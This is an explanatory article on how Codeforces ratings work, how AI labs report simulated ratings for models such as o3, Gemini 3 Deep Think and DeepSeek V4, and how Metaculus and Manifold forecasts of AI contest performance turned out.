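# Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of AI reaching Codeforces ratings

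## What a Codeforces rating measures and how AI labs report one

Codeforces is a website, founded in 2010, that runs timed programming contests and gives each contestant a numerical rating much like a chess player's. Each contest is a set of problems that ask for programs that turn some input into the right output within limits on time and memory, and the site tests every submission. From 2021 on, users of two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, asked when an AI would win such a contest, pass a given rating or overtake the best human. These questions are less exact than they look, because Codeforces and the AI companies determine ratings in different ways, and the companies' best-known figures come from reruns of past contests.

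### Rounds, ratings and titles

A round usually lasts two to three hours. In the standard format, harder problems are worth more points, each problem's value falls over time, and wrong submissions carry a penalty. During the round, contestants learn only whether a program has passed a preliminary set of tests. Each contestant's rating change depends on their rank by final score and the ratings of everyone in the round.

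Codeforces sorts its rounds into four divisions, with Division 1 the hardest, and also runs combined rounds for Divisions 1 and 2. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists the ratings required for entry: at least 1900 for Division 1, at most 2100 for Division 2, at most 1600 for Division 3 and at most 1400 for Division 4, with combined rounds open to all. Each problem also has a rating, and a contestant with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it on first sight.

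The contestant's rating extends the Elo system of chess to a field of any size. If A and B hold ratings R_A and R_B, the estimated probability that A finishes above B is

P(A above B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

According to *Open Codeforces Rating System*, a post by Codeforces founder MikeMirzayanov (2015), a contestant rated 200 points above a rival has a probability of about 0.75 of finishing higher, and a 400-point lead raises that to about 0.9. The system calculates a contestant's expected place by summing each rival's probability of finishing higher and adding one.

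If a contestant rated 1900 competes against three others rated 1500, 1900 and 2300, their probabilities of finishing above her are 0.09, 0.50 and 0.91, so her expected place is 2.5. If she comes second, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of her expected and actual places, √(2.5 × 2) ≈ 2.24, and calculates the rating at which 2.24 would have been her expected place, which is about 2010. It then moves her rating halfway there, to roughly 1955, before applying a small correction to counter rating inflation.

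The same arithmetic makes a top rating hard to keep. MikeMirzayanov reported that before one Division 1 round in 2015, the contestant known as tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Under the formula, he would have lost points even if he had finished second.

Codeforces gives contestants titles based on their ratings. A contestant is a newbie below 1200, a pupil from 1200, a specialist from 1400, an expert from 1600 and a candidate master from 1900. Master begins at 2100, international master at 2300, grandmaster at 2400, international grandmaster at 2600 and legendary grandmaster at 3000.

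### Official, performance and simulated ratings

A contestant's official rating, shown on their profile, builds up over many rounds. A performance rating describes a single round and is the rating at which that round's result would have been expected. After each round, the official rating moves only part of the way toward the performance rating. The contestant in the example performed at about 2110 when she came second, but her official rating rose only to about 1955. A contestant's performance rating in one good round can therefore be far above any official rating they could sustain.

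AI companies mostly publish a third kind of number, a simulated rating. The lab runs its model on problems from past rounds, calculates the score it would have had, finds where it would have placed in the original standings, and converts that place into a rating. Quan and colleagues do this round by round and report that the method has the same expected value as the official one, with much less variance. The mathematics is sound enough, but problems arise from the choices the lab has to make: which rounds to use, how many attempts to allow, how to penalize the model for time, and how to pick the programs it submits.

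The method of choosing which programs to submit can raise a model's rating by hundreds of points. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, along with a version tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world contest for school pupils. According to OpenAI's later report, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1 reached 1673 and the tuned version 1807. The same tuned model reached 2092 when OpenAI discarded every program that failed the sample tests printed with the problem, and 2214 with the full selection procedure, which sorted and ranked large numbers of candidate programs.

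### What a 2727 takes

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, with a reported Codeforces rating of 2727, which is in the international grandmaster range. The company had disclosed little about how it calculated the rating. In *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, Codeforces user raoxj (2024) could find only a passage from the September announcement, in which OpenAI said it had simulated contests, closely followed the competition rules and allowed 10 submissions per problem.

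For each of the eight latest rounds open to Division 1 contestants, raoxj found the person whose performance was closest to 2727 and calculated how many problems a model would have to solve to match that person's score. The calculation assumes that the model solves problems in order of difficulty, always on the first try and within the first minute, so it loses no points for time. Humans do lose points for time, because they usually solve a problem at their own level in the second half of the round, for less than 60 per cent of its value.

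In the three pure Division 1 rounds, such a model had to be certain of solving a problem rated 1600 or 1700 and have a 69 to 83 per cent chance of solving the next one, rated between 2100 and 2400. Most combined rounds required more. In three of the four for which raoxj had problem ratings, the deciding problem was rated 2500, and the model had to be certain of solving the one before it, rated 2100 to 2300. A model that always solves problems rated 1700, solves those rated 2200 three times in four and never solves those rated 2500 would perform at about 2727 in one of those Division 1 rounds but fall short in most of the combined ones.

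raoxj was careful about what to make of this. A problem late in a combined round gets a high rating partly because few people reach it in time, so a 2500 there may be no harder than a 2200 elsewhere. The easy problems at the start of a combined round also hand free points to a fast solver. Allowing for one wrong submission per problem raised the success rates the model needed, in one round from 83 to 93 per cent, but left the deciding problems where they were.

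OpenAI's report of February 2025 gave much of the missing detail on how it had rated o3. For each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the humans who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts, rather than the score for a first-minute solution. Using the model's real thinking time, on enough hardware, would have produced a higher rating. The final rating, over 12 rounds from December 2023 to August 2024, was 2724.

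The o3 model also did not solve problems in order of difficulty. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives problem-by-problem results, in which o3 missed a problem rated 2000 in one March 2024 round and solved one rated 3400 in August. So raoxj's calculation is best taken as the minimum difficulty that a solver would need to reach if it worked fast and solved problems in order, and o3 was solving some problems well above that.

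The results also show how much o3's rating depended on generating many programs and selecting among them. OpenAI sampled 1,162 programs for each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose up to ten. On one problem rated 2300, only 6 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5 per cent of the time, but the scoring function found one. With only one program per problem, o3 would have performed much worse. OpenAI placed o3 among the top 200 active participants and noted that the best humans still solved more problems.

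### Checks from outside the labs

Google DeepMind announced AlphaCode 2, a contest-programming system, in December 2023. The lab had submitted the system's programs to Codeforces from accounts named with an adjective and a noun, usually an animal. An outside analyst found the accounts and identified one full test run from late October 2023. For 11 of the run's 12 contests, the analyst recorded which problems any account had solved and how many wrong attempts came first, then looked up the rating of humans with the same result. The ratings averaged 1630, with 43 per cent of problems solved. The analyst summarized the rating as about 1650, between the 85th and 90th percentile of users, which is consistent with the 85th percentile usually given for the system.

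The analyst objected to the choice of contests. Eleven of the twelve were Division 2 rounds. The most recent was from June, although the run took place in October, and the set left out one round but included the rounds just before and after it. Codeforces had cancelled the rating changes halfway through one of the contests, so many people had probably stopped trying. The system's speed also inflated its results. It performed at 2196 in one round where contestants as low as 1640 had solved the same problems more slowly.

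Quan and colleagues also got a rating close to a lab's own figure. They used a bot to submit o1-mini's programs to Codeforces, with up to eight attempts per problem and no Division 1 rounds, and got a rating of 1578. OpenAI, which makes the model, reported 1650, according to a commenter on a September 2024 post by the Codeforces user sberens.

By mid-2025, an outside estimate of one model's rating was about 600 points below the lab's own figure. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 584 problems from Codeforces and major student contests, collected as they were published so that no model could have seen solutions. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by the skills it required. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, received the highest rating, 2116, whereas OpenAI had reported 2719. It solved 83 per cent of the problems rated up to 2000 and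 53.5 per cent of those between 2000 and 3000. None of the models tested solved a problem rated above 3000.

Much of the gap arises because Zheng and colleagues gave the model one attempt and no tools, whereas OpenAI allowed several attempts and a terminal for running code. At the medium reasoning setting, going from one attempt to ten raised the rating from 1793 to 2334. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the terminal accounts for the remaining 400 points or so. Human contestants can run their code and resubmit, so arguably the outside test was stricter and OpenAI's was closer to contest conditions. The score of zero on the hardest problems applies to models from spring 2025, and such results go out of date quickly.

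### The figures since 2024

The table gives the main reported ratings. All are simulated.

| Date | Model | Rating | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 808 | OpenAI, as quoted by sberens |
| September 2024 | o1, tuned for the informatics olympiad | 1807 | OpenAI, as quoted by sberens |
| December 2024 | o3 | 2727 | OpenAI, as reported by raoxj; 2724 in OpenAI's own report of February 2025 |
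| April 2025 | o4-mini, with a terminal | 2719 | OpenAI, as cited by Zheng and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | Google's announcement |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3206 | DeepSeek's model card |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3471 | DeepSeek's technical report |

Two of the ratings in this table come from second-hand sources. The 2727 comes from a Codeforces post, though OpenAI's later figure of 2724 nearly confirms it. OpenAI (2025) presented its coding results in charts when it launched o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and Zheng and colleagues took the 2719 from that launch.

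Differences in method may explain small gaps between ratings, but the rise from 808 to more than 3400 in two years is far too large for them to explain. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement reports the 3455 rating, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the method behind it. The company ran the model once on each of 222 problems from contests between April and October 2025, excluding problems rated 1500 or below.

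DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used a different method for its V4 models. It took 114 problems from 14 Division 1 contests, held from May to November 2025, and generated 32 programs for each problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) defines the rating as an average over all the ways of drawing ten of those 32 programs and submitting them in random order. DeepSeek used tests from outside experts instead of the Codeforces originals, and applied OpenAI's median rule for time. The V4 Pro model card lists ratings of 3206 for DeepSeek's own model, 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 3052 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing Google's 3455 with DeepSeek's 3206 is less meaningful than comparing ratings within that table, because Google's figure comes from single attempts and DeepSeek's from ten.

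Even figures from the same lab can differ between reports. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists V4 Pro at 3348, 142 points above the April figure for a model of the same name. It gives no Codeforces rating for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3, so the latest published number, 3471, is weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 perform.

The top human rating has also changed, mostly downward. The text of one Manifold market gave it as 3985 at the end of 2024. The leaderboard beside a Codeforces post of February 2025, *So it's official O3 mini reached +2k and O3 2700 ELO ratings*, showed tourist first with 3856. By May 2026, Benq was first with 3792 and tourist had fallen to eighth with 3428. DeepSeek's 3471 would have placed seventh on that list. If simulated and official ratings shared a scale, which they do only roughly, the formula would give the model about a 14 per cent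 chance of finishing above Benq in a given round. The rating needed to beat "the best human" can therefore change from month to month, unless a forecasting question specifies a fixed number.

### How Metaculus and Manifold produce a forecast

Metaculus users answer a yes-or-no question with a probability, and a question about a date or quantity with a probability distribution over the possible answers. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction that gives more weight to recent ones. Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana (Ṁ). Traders buy shares in "yes" or "no", and a "yes" share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens. A price of Ṁ0.30 therefore corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. In a market with only a few traders, one determined person can set the price,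 so the number of traders matters when interpreting it.

Both platforms settle questions by resolution criteria, the written rules on what evidence counts. These rules matter a great deal for Codeforces questions. A press release can be enough to settle a question if the rules allow a lab's simulated rating, but an official rating requires an account that has entered live rounds.

The usual measure of a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. If a question has several possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared differences for all of them. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match how often events happen. For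 a well-calibrated forecaster, about eighty of a hundred events forecast at 80 per cent should happen. Judging calibration takes many questions, and a handful of Codeforces markets is too few.

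## Metaculus questions on an AI winning a coding contest

Metaculus users correctly predicted that no AI would win a programming contest in 2023 or 2024, putting the chance at about 1 per cent when each question closed. The scores show that the 2023 forecast had been far higher for much of the year. A third question, open since 2021, is about when an AI will solve more than 80 per cent of the hardest problems in an older benchmark. No Metaculus question that names a Codeforces rating has been found, so these three are the closest matches.

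### A programming competition in 2023

Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* closed at 1 per cent, with 186 forecasters, and resolved No. It appears to come from a yearly set of questions by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Under the rules of Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest*, Alexander resolved every question in the set by his own judgement.

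The archived copies of this page and of its 2024 successor preserve neither the full resolution criteria nor the comments, so any disputes there are lost. One condition of the 2023 question survives in *2023 Prediction Evaluations* (2024), where the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed his year-old bets on Alexander's questions on Manifold. In what is evidently the entry on this question, Mowshowitz mentions that "a major news outlet" had to report the win, though not on its front page.

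In mid-February 2023, Manifold's price had been rising towards the Metaculus forecast, which was not rising. Mowshowitz thought the Metaculus forecast should be rising too, given the pace of progress and the new money and publicity around AI. He put the probability at 50 per cent or more and bought enough "yes" shares to take Manifold to 42 per cent. He lost Ṁ74 and later wrote that he had clearly been wrong. AlphaCode 2 came out in December 2023, with less than a month to go, but made no lasting difference to the forecast, which ended at 1 per cent.

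### A Codeforces contest in 2024

The next year's question, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024), specified the site. It opened on 1 January, closed on 31 December with a forecast of 0.8 per cent, and resolved No on 5 January 2025. Metaculus counted 485 forecasters that month and 489 in a page capture from October 2025.

The question was part of Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024), which offered $2,500 in prizes. Only forecasts standing on 21 January counted toward the prizes, so contestants had less reason to update afterwards. Metaculus hid the community prediction until 1 February, which kept people from copying it.

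AlphaCode 2 was already known when the question opened, so it could affect only the initial forecasts. Mowshowitz, for example, wrote in *2024 ACX Predictions* (2024) that AI had reached the 85th percentile of contestants, but that the 99.99th percentile needed to win was more than a year away. He settled on 10 per cent before looking at any market. Manifold was at 16 per cent, so he bet it down to 14 per cent and entered his original 10 per cent on Metaculus.

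He was right about 2024, but the gap closed faster than his argument implied. By December, OpenAI was reporting a rating of 2727 for o3, which would put it among the top 200 active contestants.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, eleven days before the question closed. Any rise in the forecast after the announcement had reversed by the end of the year. Forecasters had good reason to keep their forecasts low, because o3's rating came from a simulation on past rounds and OpenAI did not release the model until April 2025. A "yes" presumably required an AI to win an actual contest in the few days that remained.

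The question's title does not specify which rounds counted, which could have mattered a great deal. By the Codeforces formula, a contestant rated 2724 would have an expected place of about 2.5 against a hundred rivals rated 2000, but only about a 1 per cent chance of finishing above a single rival rated 3500. A model as strong as o3 might therefore have won an occasional Division 2 round while having almost no chance of winning one in Division 1.

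### Why the scores are lower than the final forecasts suggest

Metaculus rates a yes-or-no forecast with a baseline score, which compares it with a forecast of 50 per cent. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a formula that simplifies to

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability given to the outcome that happened. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100. Confident mistakes are very expensive. Metaculus accepts forecasts only between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, and even so the worst possible score is −897.

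Someone who forecast 0.8 per cent throughout 2024, and so gave "no" a 99.2 per cent chance, would have scored 98.8. The community scored 89.8 on the same question and only 47.2 on the 2023 question.

| Question | Final forecast | Score if held all year | Actual score | Constant forecast with that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1% | 98.6 | 47.2 | 30.6% |
| 2024 | 0.8% | 98.8 | 89.8 | 6.8% |

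The main reason is that Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open, so each day's forecast counts equally, however close it is to the end. Many sequences of forecasts could have produced the 2023 score, such as 40 per cent for eight and a half months and then 1 per cent for the rest of the year. That example fits well with Manifold's price in February. Forecasters therefore seem to have given an AI win a substantial chance for much of 2023 and lowered it as time ran out.

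For 2024, a forecast that fell in a straight line from 13.5 per cent on 1 January to zero on 31 December would score 89.8. That starting point is close to Manifold's price in early January. Forecasts of an event with a deadline often fall this way when nothing happens, so the score can be explained without a reaction to o1 in September. It doesn't rule out a reaction, though, because even a jump to 30 per cent for the eleven days after o3's announcement would have lowered the community's score by only about 1.5 points.

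Time without a forecast could also lower a score, because Metaculus gives a score of zero for the time before a first forecast. If it did this for the community prediction in January 2024, when that prediction was hidden, a steady forecast of 1.3 per cent over the other eleven months would produce the score of 89.8. But the FAQ includes no such rule for the community prediction, and Mowshowitz and Manifold were both at 10 per cent or more that January, so higher forecasts early in the year more likely explain the score. For 2023, a steady forecast of 1 per cent would score as low as 47.2 only if forecasts were missing for more than half the year.

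Metaculus also adds zeros when a question resolves before its planned closing date. That did not affect the 2024 question, which ran its full term.

The community did considerably better than its typical member. Metaculus measures this with a peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between the natural logarithm of the probability one forecast gave the actual outcome and the same logarithm for each of the others. The community's peer score was 23.6 in 2023 and 41.5 in 2024. The 2024 peer and baseline scores together imply that the geometric mean of the probabilities individuals gave "no" was only about 61 per cent, while the community gave it roughly 93 per cent. A few people who are almost sure of the wrong answer can lower a geometric mean a lot, but they have much less effect on the community prediction, which is a weighted median.

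### The 80 per cent question

In a Metaculus question that opened on 18 June 2021, forecasters predict when an AI will solve more than 80 per cent of the competition-level problems in APPS, with a single attempt at each. The question can stay open until June 2081. APPS is a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems that Dan Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues released in 2021, divided into introductory, interview and competition levels. The AI's score is measured by "strict accuracy", which means that a program counts only if it passes every test for its problem.

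This was a distant target at the time. GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, passed nearly 20 per cent of the individual tests on introductory problems when given five attempts at each problem. Passing some of a problem's tests is far easier than passing all of them.

The forecast changed little across four captures from 2025. Forecasters gave the event a 25 per cent chance of happening by the lower quartile date and a 75 per cent chance by the upper quartile date.

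| Capture | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, March 2025 | 139 | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Metaculus, 4 July 2025 | 139 | 31 July 2025 | 8 April 2027 | 7 November 2029 |
| Metaculus, 19 July 2025 | 140 | 21 July 2025 | 5 April 2027 | 12 November 2029 |
| RyanBeck's question page, October 2025 | 141 | 27 September 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 21 February 2030 |

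Only two people joined in about seven months. On 19 July the combined forecast's lower quartile was 21 July, which meant a 25 per cent chance that an AI had already passed the threshold or would do so by then. Some forecasters may have thought that existing models could already pass it and only needed to be tested. It is at least as likely that many of the forecasts were old and the forecasters had stopped checking them.

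A shortage of new results probably helped keep the median steady. OpenAI, and later Google and DeepSeek, reported their models' contest performance as Codeforces ratings. In June 2026 Wizwand, a site that collects published benchmark scores, listed 38 per cent as the best first-try result on APPS competition problems. That is surprisingly low, given that a year earlier, in the test by Zheng and colleagues, o4-mini had solved more than half of the problems rated between 2000 and 3000 in one attempt. The two problem sets differ, but the figure was most likely low because nobody had published an APPS score for a leading model.

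Even so, the lack of APPS scores cannot fully explain the flat forecast, because forecasters could have drawn conclusions from the Codeforces results. They did expect high scores on APPS's introductory problems. On a related question listed by Metaculus in March 2025, the forecast was 91.6 per cent first-try accuracy on these problems by 2025, while Wizwand's best figure was about 85 per cent. The median of 2027 for the competition level may therefore be partly a guess about when somebody would bother to test a strong model on an old benchmark. All four captures date from after o3's announcement, so they cannot show whether o1 or o3 made the median earlier.

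The question was still open in October 2025, the date of the latest capture. It could remain open for years after AI systems can pass the threshold, because it requires a result on one particular set of problems.

### AI wins in 2026

In 2026, the developers of the AI system GrandCode reported that it had placed first in live Codeforces rounds. In July, OpenAI won the World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models outscored the top human at that year's informatics olympiad.

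Only GrandCode's results match the wording of the 2024 question, which asked about a contest on Codeforces. OpenAI's AtCoder win would fit the looser wording of the 2023 question. The olympiad result would fit only if a higher score counted as a win, even for a system not competing for a medal.

The 2024 question's final forecast of 0.8 per cent is weak evidence of foresight. These wins came less than two years after it closed, and on the last day of December anyone could see that an AI had not won and had only hours left. The forecasts from January are more informative, but even a good score on those is little evidence of what people expected in later years. A forecaster who thought an AI would never win, and held the minimum forecast of 0.1 per cent all year, would have scored 99.9. Another who expected the first win in 2026, but gave a 5 per cent chance of one in 2024, would have scored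 92.6. The first forecaster would have scored higher despite being wrong about where the technology was going. Separate forecasts for 2025 and 2026, made at the start of 2024, would have distinguished between them.

An earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress offers a broader sample. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. About 70 per cent of the closing forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range. The average log score for all the closing forecasts, where higher is better, was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about dates and quantities. Prieto found that forecasters had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications, and had been significantly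 less optimistic about benchmark results.

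## Manifold markets on the best AI rating by the end of 2025

In April 2025, traders in two Manifold markets thought an AI would probably reach a Codeforces rating of about 4000 by the end of the year, which would have put it above the best human. The highest rating any lab is known to have published in 2025 was 2748. Stephen McAleese, a Manifold user, opened one of the markets, on whether a lab would report a rating above 3985. Another user, Bayesian, opened the other, which divided the possible ratings into seven brackets. The archived copies of both markets predate the deadline, so they don't show the official resolutions, but the published ratings suggest that McAleese's resolved to "no" and Bayesian's to the lowest bracket.

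### A rating above 3985

Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* would resolve "yes" if any AI lab announced and verified a rating above 3985 by the end of 2025. McAleese took this threshold from the top of the Codeforces leaderboard at the end of 2024.

These rules did not require an AI to enter a live round. McAleese treated o3's simulated 2727 as an AI rating, so he would presumably have accepted another simulated rating. The meaning of "verified" is less clear, because the rules do not specify who had to check a rating or how.

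A hypothetical round with one contestant rated 3800, ten rated 3500 and a hundred rated 3000 illustrates how demanding the threshold was. By the Codeforces formula, a model rated 3985 would have an expected place of about 2.2 in that field, and a model rated 2748 would have one of about 93.

The threshold was fixed, so a model rated 3900 would have been too low for a "yes", even though it would have exceeded the highest human rating in February 2025, which was 3856.

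The table shows the surviving prices. The January and July prices come from the market's own page. The others come from lists of related questions on two other Manifold pages, *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%* and Bayesian's market *Top score on codeforces by an AI model*. Those lists leave out the number of traders. The last column gives each price's Brier score if the market resolved "no".

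| Capture in 2025 | Chance of "yes" | Traders | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | 69% | 3 | 0.48 |
| 31 January | 42% | 6 | 0.18 |
| 22 February | 61% | not shown | 0.37 |
| 4, 5 and 12 April | 68% | not shown | 0.46 |
| 12 July | 25% | 25 | 0.06 |
| 18 December | 35% | not shown | 0.12 |

The January prices are very weak evidence. Three people had traded Ṁ72 by 9 January, and six had traded Ṁ184 by the end of the month. One person with a small stake could have caused the whole drop from 69 to 42 per cent. The 25 per cent price on 12 July is the best supported of the year, because total trading had reached Ṁ2,269 by then.

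The December price is odd because "no" shares still cost only Ṁ0.65 with two weeks left and no published rating anywhere near 3985. A buyer would have made a 54 per cent profit by New Year if the market resolved "no". The list on Manifold may have been out of date when the page was stored, but it probably dated from after July, because its price for an AI scoring above 80 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in 2025 was 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in July. Perhaps few people were still watching McAleese's market, or some traders hoped that he would accept a contest win as proof.

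### Releases and remarks during the year

The optimism of early 2025 was based on how quickly OpenAI's reported ratings had risen, from 1673 for o1 to 2727 for o3 in about three months. Another 1,258 points would match the best human. At a similar running cost, each new OpenAI model had scored roughly 400 points higher than the one before. A forecaster who expected a new model every three months could project 2400 in March, 2800 in June, 3200 in September and 3600 in December. The most expensive version of o3 was about 700 points above the cheap one, and adding that gap to the December figure gives 4300.

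Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, encouraged this view at an event in Tokyo. He said that the company's first reasoning model had ranked around one-millionth among competitive programmers, a later one had reached the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He added that an internal model now ranked about 50th and "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". The remarks circulated as video clips. The University of Tokyo's *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025) dates the event to 3 February, although the university's summary of the discussion does not mention Codeforces.

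Altman gave a rank but no rating, and he gave no details of how OpenAI had measured the rank. His prediction could also have come true without McAleese's market resolving "yes", since a rating just above 3856 would have been enough for first place on the February leaderboard.

The price rose from 42 to 61 per cent between 31 January and 22 February. During that period, Altman gave his talk and Codeforces users discussed the rating of o3-mini, OpenAI's smaller model, which had passed 2000. Without a record of individual trades, there is no way to tell whether either event affected the price. The market had six traders at the end of January, so one new trader may have been enough to cause the rise.

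The fall from 68 per cent in April to 25 per cent in July is easier to explain. In April OpenAI launched o4-mini with a rating of 2719, slightly below o3's December rating. On 10 June it released o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, with a rating of 2748. The highest published rating had risen by 21 points in six months, but the projection required a rise of hundreds. Traders may have responded to this slow progress, or only to the approaching deadline.

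A few days after the July capture, an OpenAI model came second in a final held by AtCoder, the Japanese contest site. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked alone for ten hours under the same rules as the human contestants and lost the lead near the end to a veteran, FakePsyho. The result gave McAleese's traders only indirect evidence, because contestants in that final spend the ten hours improving approximate solutions to an optimization problem, whereas a Codeforces round tests whether they can find exact solutions quickly.

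### Seven brackets and one confident forecast

Bayesian's market was about the best score an AI model would achieve by the end of 2025. An announcement from a reliable source counted, even if the model was not publicly available. Bayesian defined reliable sources as ones that "seem to not be lying". The rules did not mention verification, so a lab could have settled the market with a single credible statement about an internal model.

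Manifold traders put the chance of a rating of 4000 or more at 66 per cent on 4 April, 69 per cent on 5 April and 72 per cent on 12 April, by which time 28 people had taken part. The table gives Manifold's probabilities on 12 April and the Brier score they would receive under each possible outcome.

| Best rating by the end of 2025 | Price | Brier score if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2750 | 1% | 1.52 |
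| 2750 to 3000 | 1.2% | 1.51 |
| 3000 to 3250 | 3% | 1.48 |
| 3250 to 3500 | 7% | 1.40 |
| 3500 to 3750 | 8% | 1.38 |
| 3750 to 4000 | 8% | 1.38 |
| 4000 or more | 72% | 0.10 |

If the best rating was below 2750, the calculation is

(0.01 − 1)² + 0.012² + 0.03² + 0.07² + 0.08² + 0.08² + 0.72² ≈ 1.52

The worst possible score is 2. Someone who knew nothing and gave each bracket a one-in-seven chance would have scored 0.86 whatever happened.

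The 12 April prices are hard to reconcile with McAleese's market. Traders put 4000 at 72 per cent and 3985 at 68 per cent, but any rating of 4000 is also above 3985, so under the same rules the higher threshold could not be more likely. Bayesian's looser standard of evidence could justify a gap of that size, though it is as likely that nobody had bothered to trade the difference away.

Traders were much less confident about AI's ability in programming in general than in contest problems. On the same day, they gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would surpass all living humans in coding ability by January 2027, an outcome predicted in the scenario *AI 2027*.

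### The highest rating published in 2025

OpenAI's rating of 2748 for o3-pro is the highest found for the year. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’* lists it alongside 2517 for o3 and 1707 for o1-pro, all on a first attempt. OpenAI ran o3 at medium effort for this comparison, which helps to explain why its rating was 210 points below the 2727 from December. On the same test, o3-pro beat o3 by 231 points, so the 21-point rise since December understates the company's progress. It was still 1,237 points short of McAleese's threshold.

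On this evidence, McAleese's market should have resolved "no". Bayesian's should have resolved to the lowest bracket, by a margin of two points, and the prices from 12 April would then have a Brier score of 1.52. A rating of 2750 would have changed the winning bracket but improved the score by less than 0.01, because the Brier score does not depend on how close a wrong bracket is to the right one.

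Google announced a rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think on 12 February 2026, six weeks after the end-of-2025 deadline. The Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) pointed out that the model had achieved this without tools, so it could not run its programs before submitting them. If Google had announced the rating in December, the April prices would have scored 1.40, still far worse than equal odds on all seven brackets.

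### Whether a perfect ICPC score was worth 4000

The best argument that an AI reached the level of a 4000 Codeforces rating in 2025 is OpenAI's result at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), which gives no Codeforces ratings. In the finals, university teams of three share one computer and have five hours to solve a set of problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in 2025, while the best human team solved 11. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that, according to OpenAI, this score would have earned a human team first place.

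The software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected the details from OpenAI's researchers. GPT-5 and an unreleased reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the unreleased model chose which to submit. GPT-5's solutions to 11 problems were correct on the first submission. The unreleased model solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission. OpenAI had not trained the models specifically for the contest. The models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access.

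Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier version of the Google model, took part remotely under the organizers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. It solved 10 problems in a combined time of 677 minutes, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have put it second among the university teams.

In about March 2025, Simon Skade forecast when an AI would reach 4000 on Codeforces, almost the same threshold as in the Manifold markets. He gave a 10 per cent chance of this happening within nine months, 50 per cent within two and a half years and 90 per cent within eleven and a half years. About a month after the ICPC finals, he revisited the forecast in *I updated my timelines* and called OpenAI's win "sorta equivalent" to a rating of 4000 because of the margin of victory. He concluded that AI was improving faster than he had expected and that competitive programming took less general intelligence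 than he had thought.

A commenter replied that AI surpassing humans at one more skill should change nobody's mind by now. Programs are easy to check automatically and so convenient for training, whereas many important tasks have no such test. The commenter considered the written proofs at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad more telling. Skade answered that he had to change his view because it had happened earlier than he predicted, and that someone who already expected it might not need to.

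Whether Skade's forecast was good depends on whether the ICPC result counts. If it does, the event happened six months after his forecast, before the date by which he gave it a 10 per cent chance. If only a Codeforces rating counts, he was far closer than the Manifold traders, who put the chance for 2025 near 70 per cent at about the time he put it at little more than 10 per cent.

The case for counting it is weak. A first place does not correspond to any particular rating, because the Codeforces formula gives every contestant, however strong, an expected place slightly worse than first. A single win is also compatible with a wide range of ratings, since someone rated 300 points below a rival still finishes ahead about 15 per cent of the time. Many of the highest-rated people on Codeforces cannot enter the ICPC because they are no longer students. A Google model that would have placed second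 in September belonged to the same line as one that Google rated at 3455 the following February, which suggests that an excellent ICPC result can go with a rating well below 4000. However, OpenAI's system solved two more problems than Google's, so it may have been considerably stronger.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, took a middle position that September. It described coding as nearly a solved game, like chess, but noted that a few dozen humans were still ahead of AI on Codeforces. That estimate is close to the rank Altman gave in February, about 50th, and OpenAI had not published a better rank since.

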